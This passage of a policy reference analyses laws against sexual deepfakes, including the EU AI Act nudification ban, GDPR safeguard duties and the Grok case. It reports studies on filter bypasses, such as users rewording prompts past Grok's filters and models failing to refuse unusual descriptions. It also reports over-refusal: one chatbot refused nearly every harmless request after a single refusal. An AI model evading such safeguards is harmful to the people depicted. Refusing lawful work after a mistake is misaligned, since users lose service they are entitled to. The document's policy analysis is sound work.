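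| England and Wales: section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, and so is requesting it | No | No |
| United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 | No | Not if publication caused harm | No |
| Canada: Bill C-16, as introduced in December 2025 | No | No | No |
| Italy: offence created in October 2025 | No | No, but sharing must cause harm | No |
| EU: Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women | No | No, but serious harm must be likely | No |

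Section 138 came into force on 6 February 2026, about a month after the surge of pictures on X, and doesn't apply to anything done before then. It created two offences, one for making a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent and one for requesting such an image. The request is a crime even if nobody produces the image, so someone who asks strangers on a forum to make a fake nude of a former classmate can commit an offence even if nobody replies.

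The prosecution has to show that the person in the picture did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. The defendant's motive is irrelevant, although a reasonable excuse is a defence. The offence that the previous government proposed in 2024 would have required proof that the defendant wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification. A defendant could have argued that they were joking or trying out the software.

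The American act punishes people who knowingly publish an intimate fake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The act also covers some threats to publish, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove a picture after a valid request. Someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private commits no crime under this act, though some state laws go further.

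Canada's existing offence covers sharing an intimate recording of a person without their consent, but it was unclear whether that included pictures made without a camera. Bill C-16 proposed to extend the offence to sharing realistic generated pictures, but not to making them in private. Under the existing offence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant intended to cause distress. It is enough that the defendant knew the person had not consented or was reckless about it.

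In Italy, a case starts only if the victim complains (Shultz, 2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*), so the victim must first discover the picture. The EU directive sets a minimum for all member states, which have until June 2027 to put it into national law. The directive covers people who create a sexual deepfake and then make it accessible to the public, so a country can comply without criminalising private creation.

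None of the five has a separate offence for the software's maker. A toolmaker could be liable as an accomplice, but a prosecutor would usually have to show that it knew about the crime or meant to help, which is difficult when the tool also has lawful uses. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and in January 2026 it chose the Crime and Policing Bill as the means. Ministers described the target as tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images, which fits a dedicated nudification app much better than a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok.

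### What the EU now prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists prohibited practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, added two more. Its short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI, and it is separate from the omnibus proposal on the GDPR.

The first addition, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate material of a real person without that person's consent. It bans placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it, subject to conditions that differ for suppliers and users. Point (bb) applies the same rule to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. Its only exception is for people with a legal right to generate CSAM, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies.

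Point (ba) applies only to realistic material. Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory introduction, defines this as presenting the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way. The setting can be absurd and the body need not match the person's own, so a company can't avoid the ban by arguing that its software invented the body. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Unlike the Statement, it also covers sound on its own, which would include a fake recording of someone having sex.

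The person must also be identifiable, a term the GDPR uses too. Point (ba) therefore does not cover a realistic nude of an adult who does not exist.

The material must show either the person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The European Union counts the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae as intimate parts. Recital 12 expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these, as well as apps for trying on clothes virtually. Most pictures of women in bikinis are therefore outside the ban, even when the woman never agreed and finds the picture humiliating. This is a large gap, given that the Grok pictures drew more public attention to the problem than any small nudification site had (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The English offence is wider here, because it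 can also cover a picture of someone wearing only underwear.

A system that edits an existing intimate picture comes under the ban only if it exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual act. Changing the background, adding a caption or brightening the picture doesn't count. Point (ba) doesn't cover using AI to sharpen a stolen nude photograph, though sharing the result may be a crime.

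Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. If a model sells nude photographs of herself, that does not count as consent to an AI-generated video of her. A company can lawfully offer a tool for making sexual pictures of real people, but under recital 12 it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

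### When the ban catches a general-purpose generator

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, roughly the organisation that this reference calls the developer. A provider breaks the new rule if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material, as nudification sites are. A provider of a general-purpose generator breaks it only if all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training or features make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
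2. Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Grok would probably have met all three conditions in December 2025. Users repeatedly got around its filters just by rewording their prompts, which is not a technical modification, and the companies were slow to correct the misuse. However, the ban would have covered most of the pictures only if they revealed more than a bikini does.

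The third condition will probably cause the most disputes. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. The European Union gives examples ranging from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs and acting on complaints. But the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which is stricter than "sufficiently reduce". An article takes priority over a recital. No filter is perfect, so the authorities will have to tolerate some failures, but neither passage gives an acceptable failure rate. Koever reports that OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, and that users can get around those blocks too. If the leading companies' filters can be bypassed, matching the state of the art may not be enough.

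On the day the ban began, the Commission opened draft guidelines for comment until 8 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the guidelines explain how the bans apply and are to be read with its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Companies therefore have to comply before the final version exists. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, so the adequacy test in recital 12 will remain important whatever the Commission decides.

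The rule for deployers is narrower, because they break it only if they use a system with the purpose of making prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator for ordinary pictures does not break the rule, even if the generator produces a nude by accident.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity, such as a man who turns a colleague's photograph into a nude image for his own amusement. The ban can apply to the company whose tool he used, but only criminal law, or privacy law if he publishes the picture, is likely to apply to him.

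### Fines and enforcers

For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter a profitable site, so an order to withdraw the tool from the EU market could matter more. Companies slightly above the size limit, which the regulation calls small mid-caps, do not get this lower maximum for breaking the ban.

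National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, handle most cases. In Germany this is the Federal Network Agency, which Koever says received more than 40 new jobs for its AI work. The Irish authority was five months old when the ban began. Austria had not named an authority, according to its Green party, Grüne (2026).

The Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Commission is also responsible for AI systems inside very large online platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions, so the Commission, not an Irish or German authority, would decide whether to act against it. If a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has four months to say whether it will.

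The European Commission says people can complain to the responsible authority or go directly to court. It has also set up an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises.

### The first day of the ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by Indicator, which investigates digital deception. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The one site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

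The investigators also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. These measures are very unlikely to meet the standard in recital 12.

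The test is weakened by the fact that point (ba) protects only identifiable people. Strictly speaking, the sites could lawfully undress an invented adult, and a site that was excellent at detecting invented people might have accepted the picture for that reason. Nothing suggests that any of the sites could do this, but an outsider can't rule it out. Mantzarlis therefore argues that regulators need to see how the sites process uploads, or to have a legal way to test them with real photographs donated by volunteers.

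One day is also too short to judge the ban, since no authority could have investigated a site and ordered it to stop in that time. But the result shows that most of the largest operators did not leave the EU market voluntarily, although they had known the date since July.

The Commission began with the services through which people find these tools. Under the Digital Services Act, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading there. This is sensible because an anonymous operator abroad can ignore the Commission but still needs customers to find its site. The nudification sites also depended on other mainstream companies, including Cloudflare, and at least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

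### Objections to the ban

Before the law was final, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch supported a ban but worried about how far liability would reach. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wrote in *Addition to the AI Act* that nobody can guarantee that users will never get past a safeguard. They wanted the law to cover only providers that had failed to take adequate precautions, and to spare systems that users could misuse only with considerable effort.

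The final text largely follows that advice, since it requires reasonable safeguards and excludes output that needs significant technical modification. The standard is still vague, and a small developer can't know in advance how many failures an authority will accept. But a failure rate or a list of filters written into law in 2026 could be out of date within a year. Guidelines are a better place for that detail, so it is unfortunate that the final ones will come after the ban.

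Open-source developers have the more specific complaint that once they publish a model, they can't see what people do with it or switch it off. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that whoever removes the safeguards from an open model, rather than the original developer, should be liable for the new system. Koever reports that the new rules take this approach. Recital 12 also requires the authorities to consider how a provider releases its system, for example as open source, when they judge what corrections it should have made.

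Much will depend on what counts as a "significant" modification. If anyone can disable a model's nudity filter by changing a line of code, a regulator could reasonably say that the change isn't significant and hold the original developer responsible. The developer could reply that the ban covers AI systems, and that a file of model weights without an app around it is not a system. This is a serious argument because the AI Act does distinguish between models and systems, and it would leave a considerable gap in the ban if it succeeded. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly, and to cover the "gateway" pages that link to nudification tools.

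Other critics think that Europe's main problem is enforcement. Shultz searched for deepfakes of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Members in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than the others. Shultz blames weak enforcement rather than the laws. That is plausible, but the data can't prove it, because Italy's deepfake offence was less than a year old, some of the material may predate the laws, and a website abroad can show the same picture in every country.

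The Commission replies that the new ban acts earlier than the old rules. Laws on sharing and removal depend on someone finding a picture that already exists, whereas the ban lets an authority act against a nudification site before it has any victims. That is an advantage only if authorities enforce the ban. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

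### How the ban differs from privacy law

Suppose a man uses a nudification site to make a sexual picture of a colleague and sends it to a group of friends. The police would investigate what he did to her under criminal law. A market surveillance authority would examine whether the company running the site should have offered the tool under the AI Act, and it could do so without knowing about the colleague. A data protection authority would examine how the company handled her photograph and the picture made from it under the GDPR.

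The GDPR covers far more pictures than the AI Act's new prohibitions do. For example, it applies if the man asks for a picture of her in a bikini or in tears. It also gives her rights, such as the right to ask the company to erase her data. The AI Act lets her complain about the tool, but the new prohibitions give her no right to have a particular picture deleted.

The laws can apply at the same time. The European Union states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so a company with adequate filters may still lack a legal ground under the GDPR for a picture that gets through. Prosecutors can also pursue conduct that breaks the ban, as long as nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same act.

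If the man instead makes the picture at home with an open-weight model and shows it to nobody, probably neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applies to him. Making the picture is still a crime in England, but under the minimum standard in the EU directive he commits a crime only if he makes it public.

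## What counts as a robust safeguard?

A safeguard is robust if the company chose it after assessing the risks, it works in practice, and the company can support it with evidence. The Statement does not define "robust", so this standard comes from the GDPR and the Canadian Grok findings, neither of which gives an acceptable failure rate. Current generators often fail. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four image-editing systems, and even the two strictest carried out 13% and 18% of the harmful requests.

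### Data protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller to build data protection into a service while deciding how the service will work, and to keep that protection effective for as long as the service runs. This is the nearest equivalent in EU privacy law to the Statement's call for safeguards "from the outset". The AI Act's ban on nudification also requires reasonable safety measures.

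The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) let companies choose their own measures, but the measures must be robust and achieve the intended result, and companies must be able to add more if the risk grows. Companies may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but cost doesn't excuse having none. They also have to keep up with the technology on the market, so a filter that was good enough at launch can become inadequate later.

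The company must be able to show that its measures work. The EDPB suggests figures such as false negative and false positive rates. For an image generator, a false negative is a harmful picture that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a lawful request that it blocks. A company can instead explain why it considers its measures effective, which is a lenient alternative because a persuasive explanation is much easier to produce than a low error rate.

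Article 25 also bars companies from making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The EDPB takes this to mean that the person concerned should have a chance to intervene before publication. The @Grok account is hard to reconcile with that rule, because it posted altered photographs of strangers directly in public threads. The user who requested the picture was usually not the person in it, so xAI could not easily argue that the request counted as the individual's intervention.

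These duties apply to controllers. A business that builds an app on somebody else's generator has to assess the product's risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis. The GDPR merely encourages developers who are not controllers, such as those that only publish an open-weight model, to design their products with data protection in mind.

### What an impact assessment must contain

Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of sensitive data always requires one. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists other signs of high risk, including new technology, very large numbers of people and data about vulnerable people. A public image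 editor shows several of these signs, so its operator would struggle to justify not having an assessment.

The assessment must have at least four parts. For an image generator, they would look roughly like this:

1. **The processing and its purposes.** The company follows a photograph from upload to deletion and records who can see the result. It has to include the people in the pictures as well as its users.
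2. **Necessity and proportionality.** The company explains, for example, why it keeps photographs after editing them, and whether a less intrusive design would work as well.
3. **The risks to people.** These include sexual images, false scenes that damage someone's reputation, and the further spread of either.
4. **The measures against those risks.** The company describes its safeguards and how it will show that it complies with the law.

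The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) divides the third part into risks that exist even if the system works as designed and everybody follows the rules, and risks that arise from faults or malicious people. A generator that automatically posts its pictures in public creates the first kind of risk, and a user who wants to humiliate a colleague creates the second, so a company that considers only hackers and software bugs will miss both.

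Companies usually rate a risk by combining its likelihood with its severity. The EDPB adds in a footnote that even an unlikely risk can be unacceptable if the harm would be very severe. So a company can't dismiss the risk of sexual deepfakes just by predicting that they will be rare.

In the template, the company marks each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented. It may mark a safeguard as implemented only if it has evidence that the safeguard works in the live service, "not just on paper". It then reassesses the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead, change the design or abandon the project. If the remaining risk is still high, the company must consult its regulator before starting. The EDPB took comments on the template until 9 June 2026 and encouraged organisations to use it in the meantime.

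Where appropriate, the company must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use. It cannot ask everyone who might appear in an uploaded photograph, but it could ask organisations that support victims of image abuse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission offers companies voluntary discussions at the design stage so they can identify serious risks before a European launch.

A new feature doesn't always need a new assessment. Article 35 lets one assessment cover similar operations that present similar high risks, but the company must review it at least when the risk changes. A new colour filter would rarely change the risk, but a model that preserves faces much better would. So would automatic public posting, even if the underlying software stayed the same. The EDPB's template also lists a change in the social context as a reason for an assessment. If generating images that undress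 strangers suddenly became popular, the company could therefore have to review its assessment even though it had changed nothing.

### What each layer stops and misses

A developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data, so the model has fewer examples of naked bodies to learn from. This protection is part of the model itself, so it can help even when a later filter fails. But it doesn't prevent fake images of someone being arrested or crying. It also doesn't stop a user from uploading a particular woman's photograph after training.

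The developer can also train the model to refuse certain subjects. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this with a harmless subject that stood in for a forbidden one. The models usually refused requests that named the subject in the ordinary way, but mostly failed to refuse those that described it in an unusual way. A developer cannot test every possible description, so a model that refuses every phrase on a known list may still generate the subject when a request describes it differently.

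Checking the user's prompt takes little computing power and can stop a request before the system produces anything. It works best when the prompt is explicit, and much less well when the harm depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the woman in a photograph consented. Simple word lists also block innocent requests. Yang and colleagues found that one system refused every request with one harmful instruction but carried out a third of those with another, although a moderation tool had scored the two instructions as equally risky. They suspect that the system was reacting to particular words rather than their meaning.

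Software can check the photographs that users upload for nudity, children or famous faces. This can catch a stolen nude photograph even if the user only asks to brighten it. But a portrait of a colleague looks harmless even when the user wants to turn it into a sexual fake, so the software has to check the prompt as well.

Upload checks can also block edits that would protect someone. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a GPT-based image service was asked to alter a photograph of Taylor Swift so that she was no longer identifiable. The service rejected the result. It then rejected a reworded request under its rules on public figures.

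An output filter, which examines the finished picture, can catch a harmful result however the user worded the prompt. But it can't determine whether the person shown consented, and it has to distinguish beachwear from abuse. Video is harder to filter. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some harmful content appears only when the frames are seen in sequence, so a filter that checks frames one at a time could pass every frame of a harmful video.

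Some software repairs an unsafe picture instead of blocking it. In tests reported in *SafeEditor* (2025), one such tool had false positive rates of 0.35% or less on three sets of prompts, lower than those of the usual input and output filters. Repair is useful when a harmless request accidentally produces nudity. It helps less against a user who sets out to humiliate somebody, because the repaired picture may still show that person in a scene they never agreed to.

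**Known abuse images.** A hash is a short code that software calculates from a picture to identify it. A company can compare the hash of an upload with those of known child sexual abuse material without keeping the pictures themselves. xAI used the database of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, among other lists. Matching works well against pictures that somebody has already identified, including a fake that a victim has reported and another user tries to repost. It can't recognise new pictures, which make up almost all of a generator's output.

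**Accounts and rates.** A company can require users to log in, limit the number of pictures they make and suspend those who abuse the service. These measures matter because a small number of users often produce much of the abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*, which analysed data from X for 7 January 2026, found that prolific posters were responsible for substantial proportions of the abuse. But neither a limit of ten pictures a day nor a charge for access protects a woman whose former partner wants to make only one picture of her.

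After release, staff or software can monitor a service by sampling its output, looking for patterns that the filters missed and correcting them. Monitoring is the only layer designed to find failures that nobody predicted, but by then the pictures exist. Outsiders can help where output is public. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of Grok's images, was published on 5 January 2026, three days before xAI introduced its first technical restrictions. Nobody outside the company can do this for a private app, and monitoring by the company raises privacy questions because it involves examining users' private requests.

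### A million edits a day

Suppose an image generator receives 1,000,000 edit requests a day, and 1% of them are for intimate images of real people who have not consented. That makes 10,000 harmful requests a day. Assume for simplicity that the other 990,000 are lawful.

Suppose a generator receives a million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. A filter that stops 99% of the harmful requests still lets 100 through each day, or 36,500 a year. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful requests, it stops 4,950 of them a day, which is a third of the 14,850 requests it blocks in total. A company that suspended every user after one blocked request would therefore punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

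If the company adds a second filter with the same error rates and blocks any request that either filter flags, the benefit depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through | Lawful edits blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100 | 4,950 |
| Two filters, independent errors | 1 | about 9,875 |
| Two filters, half their errors shared | 50 | 7,425 |
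| Two filters, all their errors shared | 100 | 4,950 |

If the errors are independent, the second filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests that the first one missed. It also blocks about 4,925 more lawful edits, or roughly 50 for each additional harmful request it catches. If both filters make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds expense without catching any more harmful requests.

Real filters probably miss some, but not all, of the same requests. Two filters that read the same prompt, or that learned from the same examples, are likely to have many misses in common. A prompt filter and an output filter should have fewer, because they examine different things. Even these two may both fail on a bikini picture if the company's rules don't clearly say whether it counts as intimate. A company that reports only "multiple layers" therefore hasn't shown how much protection they give together,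 and has to test the whole system to do so.

The company could also block a request only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, this would block only 25 lawful edits but let through 199 harmful requests. The better arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For intimate images of real people, blocking thousands of lawful edits is probably justified, because most of those users would lose only a few minutes, while a harmful image can do much more damage to the person it depicts.

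The average also doesn't show which users the errors affect. In *The Violation State* (2026), a chatbot that had already refused one image request refused 116 of 120 harmless ones in the same conversations, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 harmless requests in ordinary conversations. One mistaken refusal could therefore make the service almost useless to a user for the rest of the conversation.

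### The safeguards on Grok

Grok had most of these layers before the surge of December 2025. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that it filtered for words such as "child", moderated content and matched hashes. The OPC found these safeguards too weak and attributed the weakness to poor risk assessment before release.

X Corp. had assessed the Aurora image model but did not add its successor, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026. That was eight months after the switch and more than two months after the scandal began.

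xAI's own assessment covered Grok in general. It recognised that somebody could use the system to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Apart from existing safeguards, its answer was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in, so that more misuse would come from accounts it could ban. xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. According to the OPC, it never considered that large numbers of users might make them if the safeguards were insufficient.

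Criticism of the low rating doesn't depend on hindsight, because xAI had described the misuse in advance. The rating also fits poorly with the EDPB's view that very severe harm can be unacceptable even when it is unlikely. That view doesn't bind a Canadian regulator, and the EDPB published it after the surge, but sexual blackmail was already known to cause severe harm.

xAI had no separate assessment for the public @Grok account. It argued that the account involved no new data processing and merely gave users another way to generate a picture and post it on X. The OPC accepted that the processing was not new, but still wanted a separate assessment, because anyone who can see the thread can see the result. This is the better view. A private picture and one posted under the victim's own photograph can come from identical software and cause very different harm. The GDPR would probably lead to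 the same answer, since a single assessment can cover several operations only if their high risks are similar.

The companies were also slow to respond. They began searching for harmful posts and removing them as soon as X Corp. started its crisis protocol, but they took more than ten days to introduce the first technical limits, a delay the OPC called "insufficient and untimely". X Corp. wrote in its updated assessment that the incident was evidence that the protocol was effective, but did not explain there what the protocol involved.

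In March 2026, X Corp. told the OPC that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The OPC pointed out that the starting total was unknown. In the example of a million edits, a cut from 100 harmful pictures a day to 50 would modestly improve a fairly good system, while a cut from 10,000 to 5,000 would still leave a terrible one. The New York Times estimate for the surge comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Half of that would still be 100,000, though not all of those images showed real people who had not consented. xAI gave no figures for its separate app and website.

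The companies later described further safeguards. xAI said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting pictures of minors, and had updated its real-time monitoring. It also said it had stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in one part of its app and limited them in another, and was testing a system that would take more account of a prompt's context.

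The OPC found these measures encouraging but unproven. The companies had described their safeguards and what they hoped to achieve, for example that the safeguards "will improve" xAI's ability to detect problems, but had not shown how often the safeguards worked. The OPC therefore did not consider the complaint resolved when it published its findings in June 2026, although the companies promised quarterly reports with statistics.

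The companies could have reported how many harmful test requests each version of Grok refused before and after the changes, and how many violations they found in a random sample of its output. Those figures would have given the OPC evidence to judge, though they would not have settled what counts as adequate. The companies could fairly object that the OPC never told them what success rate would be enough, and it's impossible to prove that a filter will stop every future attempt.

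### How often do current generators refuse?

Soon after X announced new restrictions on Grok, nine reporters tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They invented scenarios in which the people in the photographs had not consented. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. In 17 of those 45, the reporters had told Grok that the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

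In a second round later that month, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases. The Independent reported that Reuters could not tell whether the improvement came from changes to the model or policy, or from randomness. With samples this small, chance is a realistic explanation. According to Malwarebytes, Grok explicitly rejected only seven requests as inappropriate. Other requests failed because it returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else.

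The Reuters test shows that much better protection than Grok's was possible, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly identical requests and declined them all. It doesn't show how well Grok blocked full nudity or explicit sex acts, because Reuters didn't ask for those. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later WIRED test in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked prompts for degrading pictures of famous women, while Gemini rejected one and carried out another.

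The developers' own accounts are much less informative. Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for NCII. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use. Neither answer, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, included an error rate. The Centre for Information Resilience argues that even basic safeguards can work, because ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have had far less visible abuse than Grok. That is plausible, but those tools do not reply with pictures in public threads on X, so outsiders would see less of any abuse.

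Yang and colleagues studied image editing more systematically. They took 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, across 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They paired each image with nine instructions, which were neutral (such as improving the picture's quality), protective (such as hiding sensitive content) or harmful. This produced 5,940 requests for each system.

| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits to unsafe images blocked | Harmless edits wrongly blocked |
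|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen through Alibaba's API | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether Gemini and GPT carried out an edit depended far more on the instruction than on the image. When an instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the image was safe. Sexual images were the main exception. Across all types of instruction, Gemini carried out only 24% of edits to unsafe sexual images and GPT 15%, compared with well over half for unsafe images in general. The researchers think this reflects years of work on detecting nudity.

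It is debatable whether a system should refuse a neutral edit to an unsafe image, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, someone may want to brighten an intimate photograph of themselves. Refusing protective edits is harder to justify, yet Gemini and GPT refused about a fifth of them when the image was unsafe.

These figures make the filter in the example above look optimistic. A system that stopped 87.1% of 10,000 harmful requests a day would let 1,290 through. Gemini wrongly blocked only 3.6% of harmless edits to a separate set of everyday photographs, but at that rate the filter in the example would still stop more than 35,000 lawful edits a day. The comparison is rough, because the study covered many subjects besides intimate images and did not test whether anyone had consented. The researchers also tested just one model from each family, including OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, so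 the results may not apply to newer ones.

The two Qwen versions are closely related, but the local one, which ran without its operator's filters, refused nothing. In 2025, Potter and colleagues found the same pattern among seven video generators. None of the four open models refused any harmful request. Among the commercial ones, Amazon's Nova Reel refused 81% of directly harmful prompts, Luma 42% and Pika 5%. When the harmful intent was less obvious, Nova Reel's rate fell to 46%, Luma's to 8% and Pika's to zero. Some of the researchers worked at Amazon, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

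Refusals only partly explain how often a model produces harmful content. The open model VideoCrafter2 never refused, yet it produced harmful content for 24% of the prompts, compared with 40% for Pika. The researchers suggest that limited ability explains some of the lower rates. A weak model can fail to make what the user wants, but this protection disappears as models improve.

*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tested generators that turn a still image into a video, which is closer to what someone would do with a photograph of a colleague. The two commercial models were safer overall than the three open ones. Scores for unsafe output, where lower is better, ranged from 17.1 for the commercial Gen3-Turbo to 44.5 for the open CogVideoX.

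A high refusal rate can also mislead. *ICAT* (2026) tested video generators with requests to show physical hazards, not abuse. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 42% of the requests and Google's Veo 3.1 refused 2.1%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Sora's includes repeated attempts after earlier refusals and Veo automatically rewrote every prompt. Neither rate measures how the systems would handle a request for a sexual image of a real person. A regulator would need separate results for that kind of request, including how many lawful ones the system blocked.

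## What must users and depicted people be told?

Users need to know what an image generator can do, what its operator blocks and what happens if they abuse it. Depicted people need to know that a company has handled their picture and where to complain. The GDPR requires companies to inform both groups, but a company often can't reach someone whose photograph a stranger has uploaded. The EU AI Act also requires marks and labels on generated pictures, which help viewers more than the people shown.

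### What "meaningful transparency" requires

The Statement's signatories want transparency about capabilities, safeguards, acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse, but don't say how much detail is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) offer a useful test, although they deal with a different duty. Information is not clear if people can easily miss it, for example because it appears only in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use. By that standard, a sufficient disclosure would probably cover the following:

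| Subject | What a user needs to know | What a depicted person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether the tool edits photographs of real people, and whether the results are public by default | That strangers can put their face into a realistic picture or video |
| Safeguards | Which kinds of request the company blocks, and that it sometimes blocks lawful ones | How often harmful requests get through in tests |
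| Acceptable uses | Rules with borderline examples, such as swimwear and satire | Whether the company requires their consent, and how it checks |
| Misuse | When the company warns, suspends or reports users, and how they can appeal | What the company does about the picture and the account after a complaint |

Companies do best at explaining what their tools can do. Google's avatar instructions and OpenAI's safety page for Sora both told people how to control the use of their own likeness, but this information mainly helps people who enrol their likeness.

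Companies disclose much less about how well their safeguards work. Meta, OpenAI and X Corp. gave no error rate in their reported answers after the Grok scandal.

xAI's rules on acceptable use prohibited pornographic depictions of real people but didn't make clear whether a user could generate an image of a stranger in a bikini. Sora had a clearer rule, that everyone in an uploaded photograph must have consented, but users could easily break it.

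xAI's risk assessment relied partly on banning abusive accounts. A ban deters only people who know about it, so the company should explain its policy where users type their prompts. It should also say whether one blocked request counts against a user, since filters stop many innocent people.

### Why a label is not enough

The text the EDPS published does not ask companies to label their output. This omission is sensible in a document about depicted people, because viewers can learn from a label that a scene is invented, but the label doesn't give the person shown any say, for example when someone generates a nude image of a colleague without her consent.

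The European Commission likewise says that the labels EU law requires should not affect whether a picture is illegal. The guidelines give the example of a labelled deepfake reported as child sexual abuse material. Labels can matter in a defamation case, where the question is what viewers believed.

### Marking and labelling under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark generated pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can read, and requires deployers to visibly disclose deepfakes. DLA Piper (2026) calls the first duty marking and the second labelling. A deployer can't rely on the developer's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice a label without special tools.

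Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, the day the nudification ban took effect, to start marking. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Jarovsky, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps is the lower of the two.

Developers don't have to mark routine edits. The European Commission lists sharpening, minor cropping and colouring a black-and-white photograph among the exceptions, so someone who has an old wedding photograph coloured would probably receive an unmarked file. The developer would have to mark the picture if the software invented a new face for a damaged part or changed someone's body shape.

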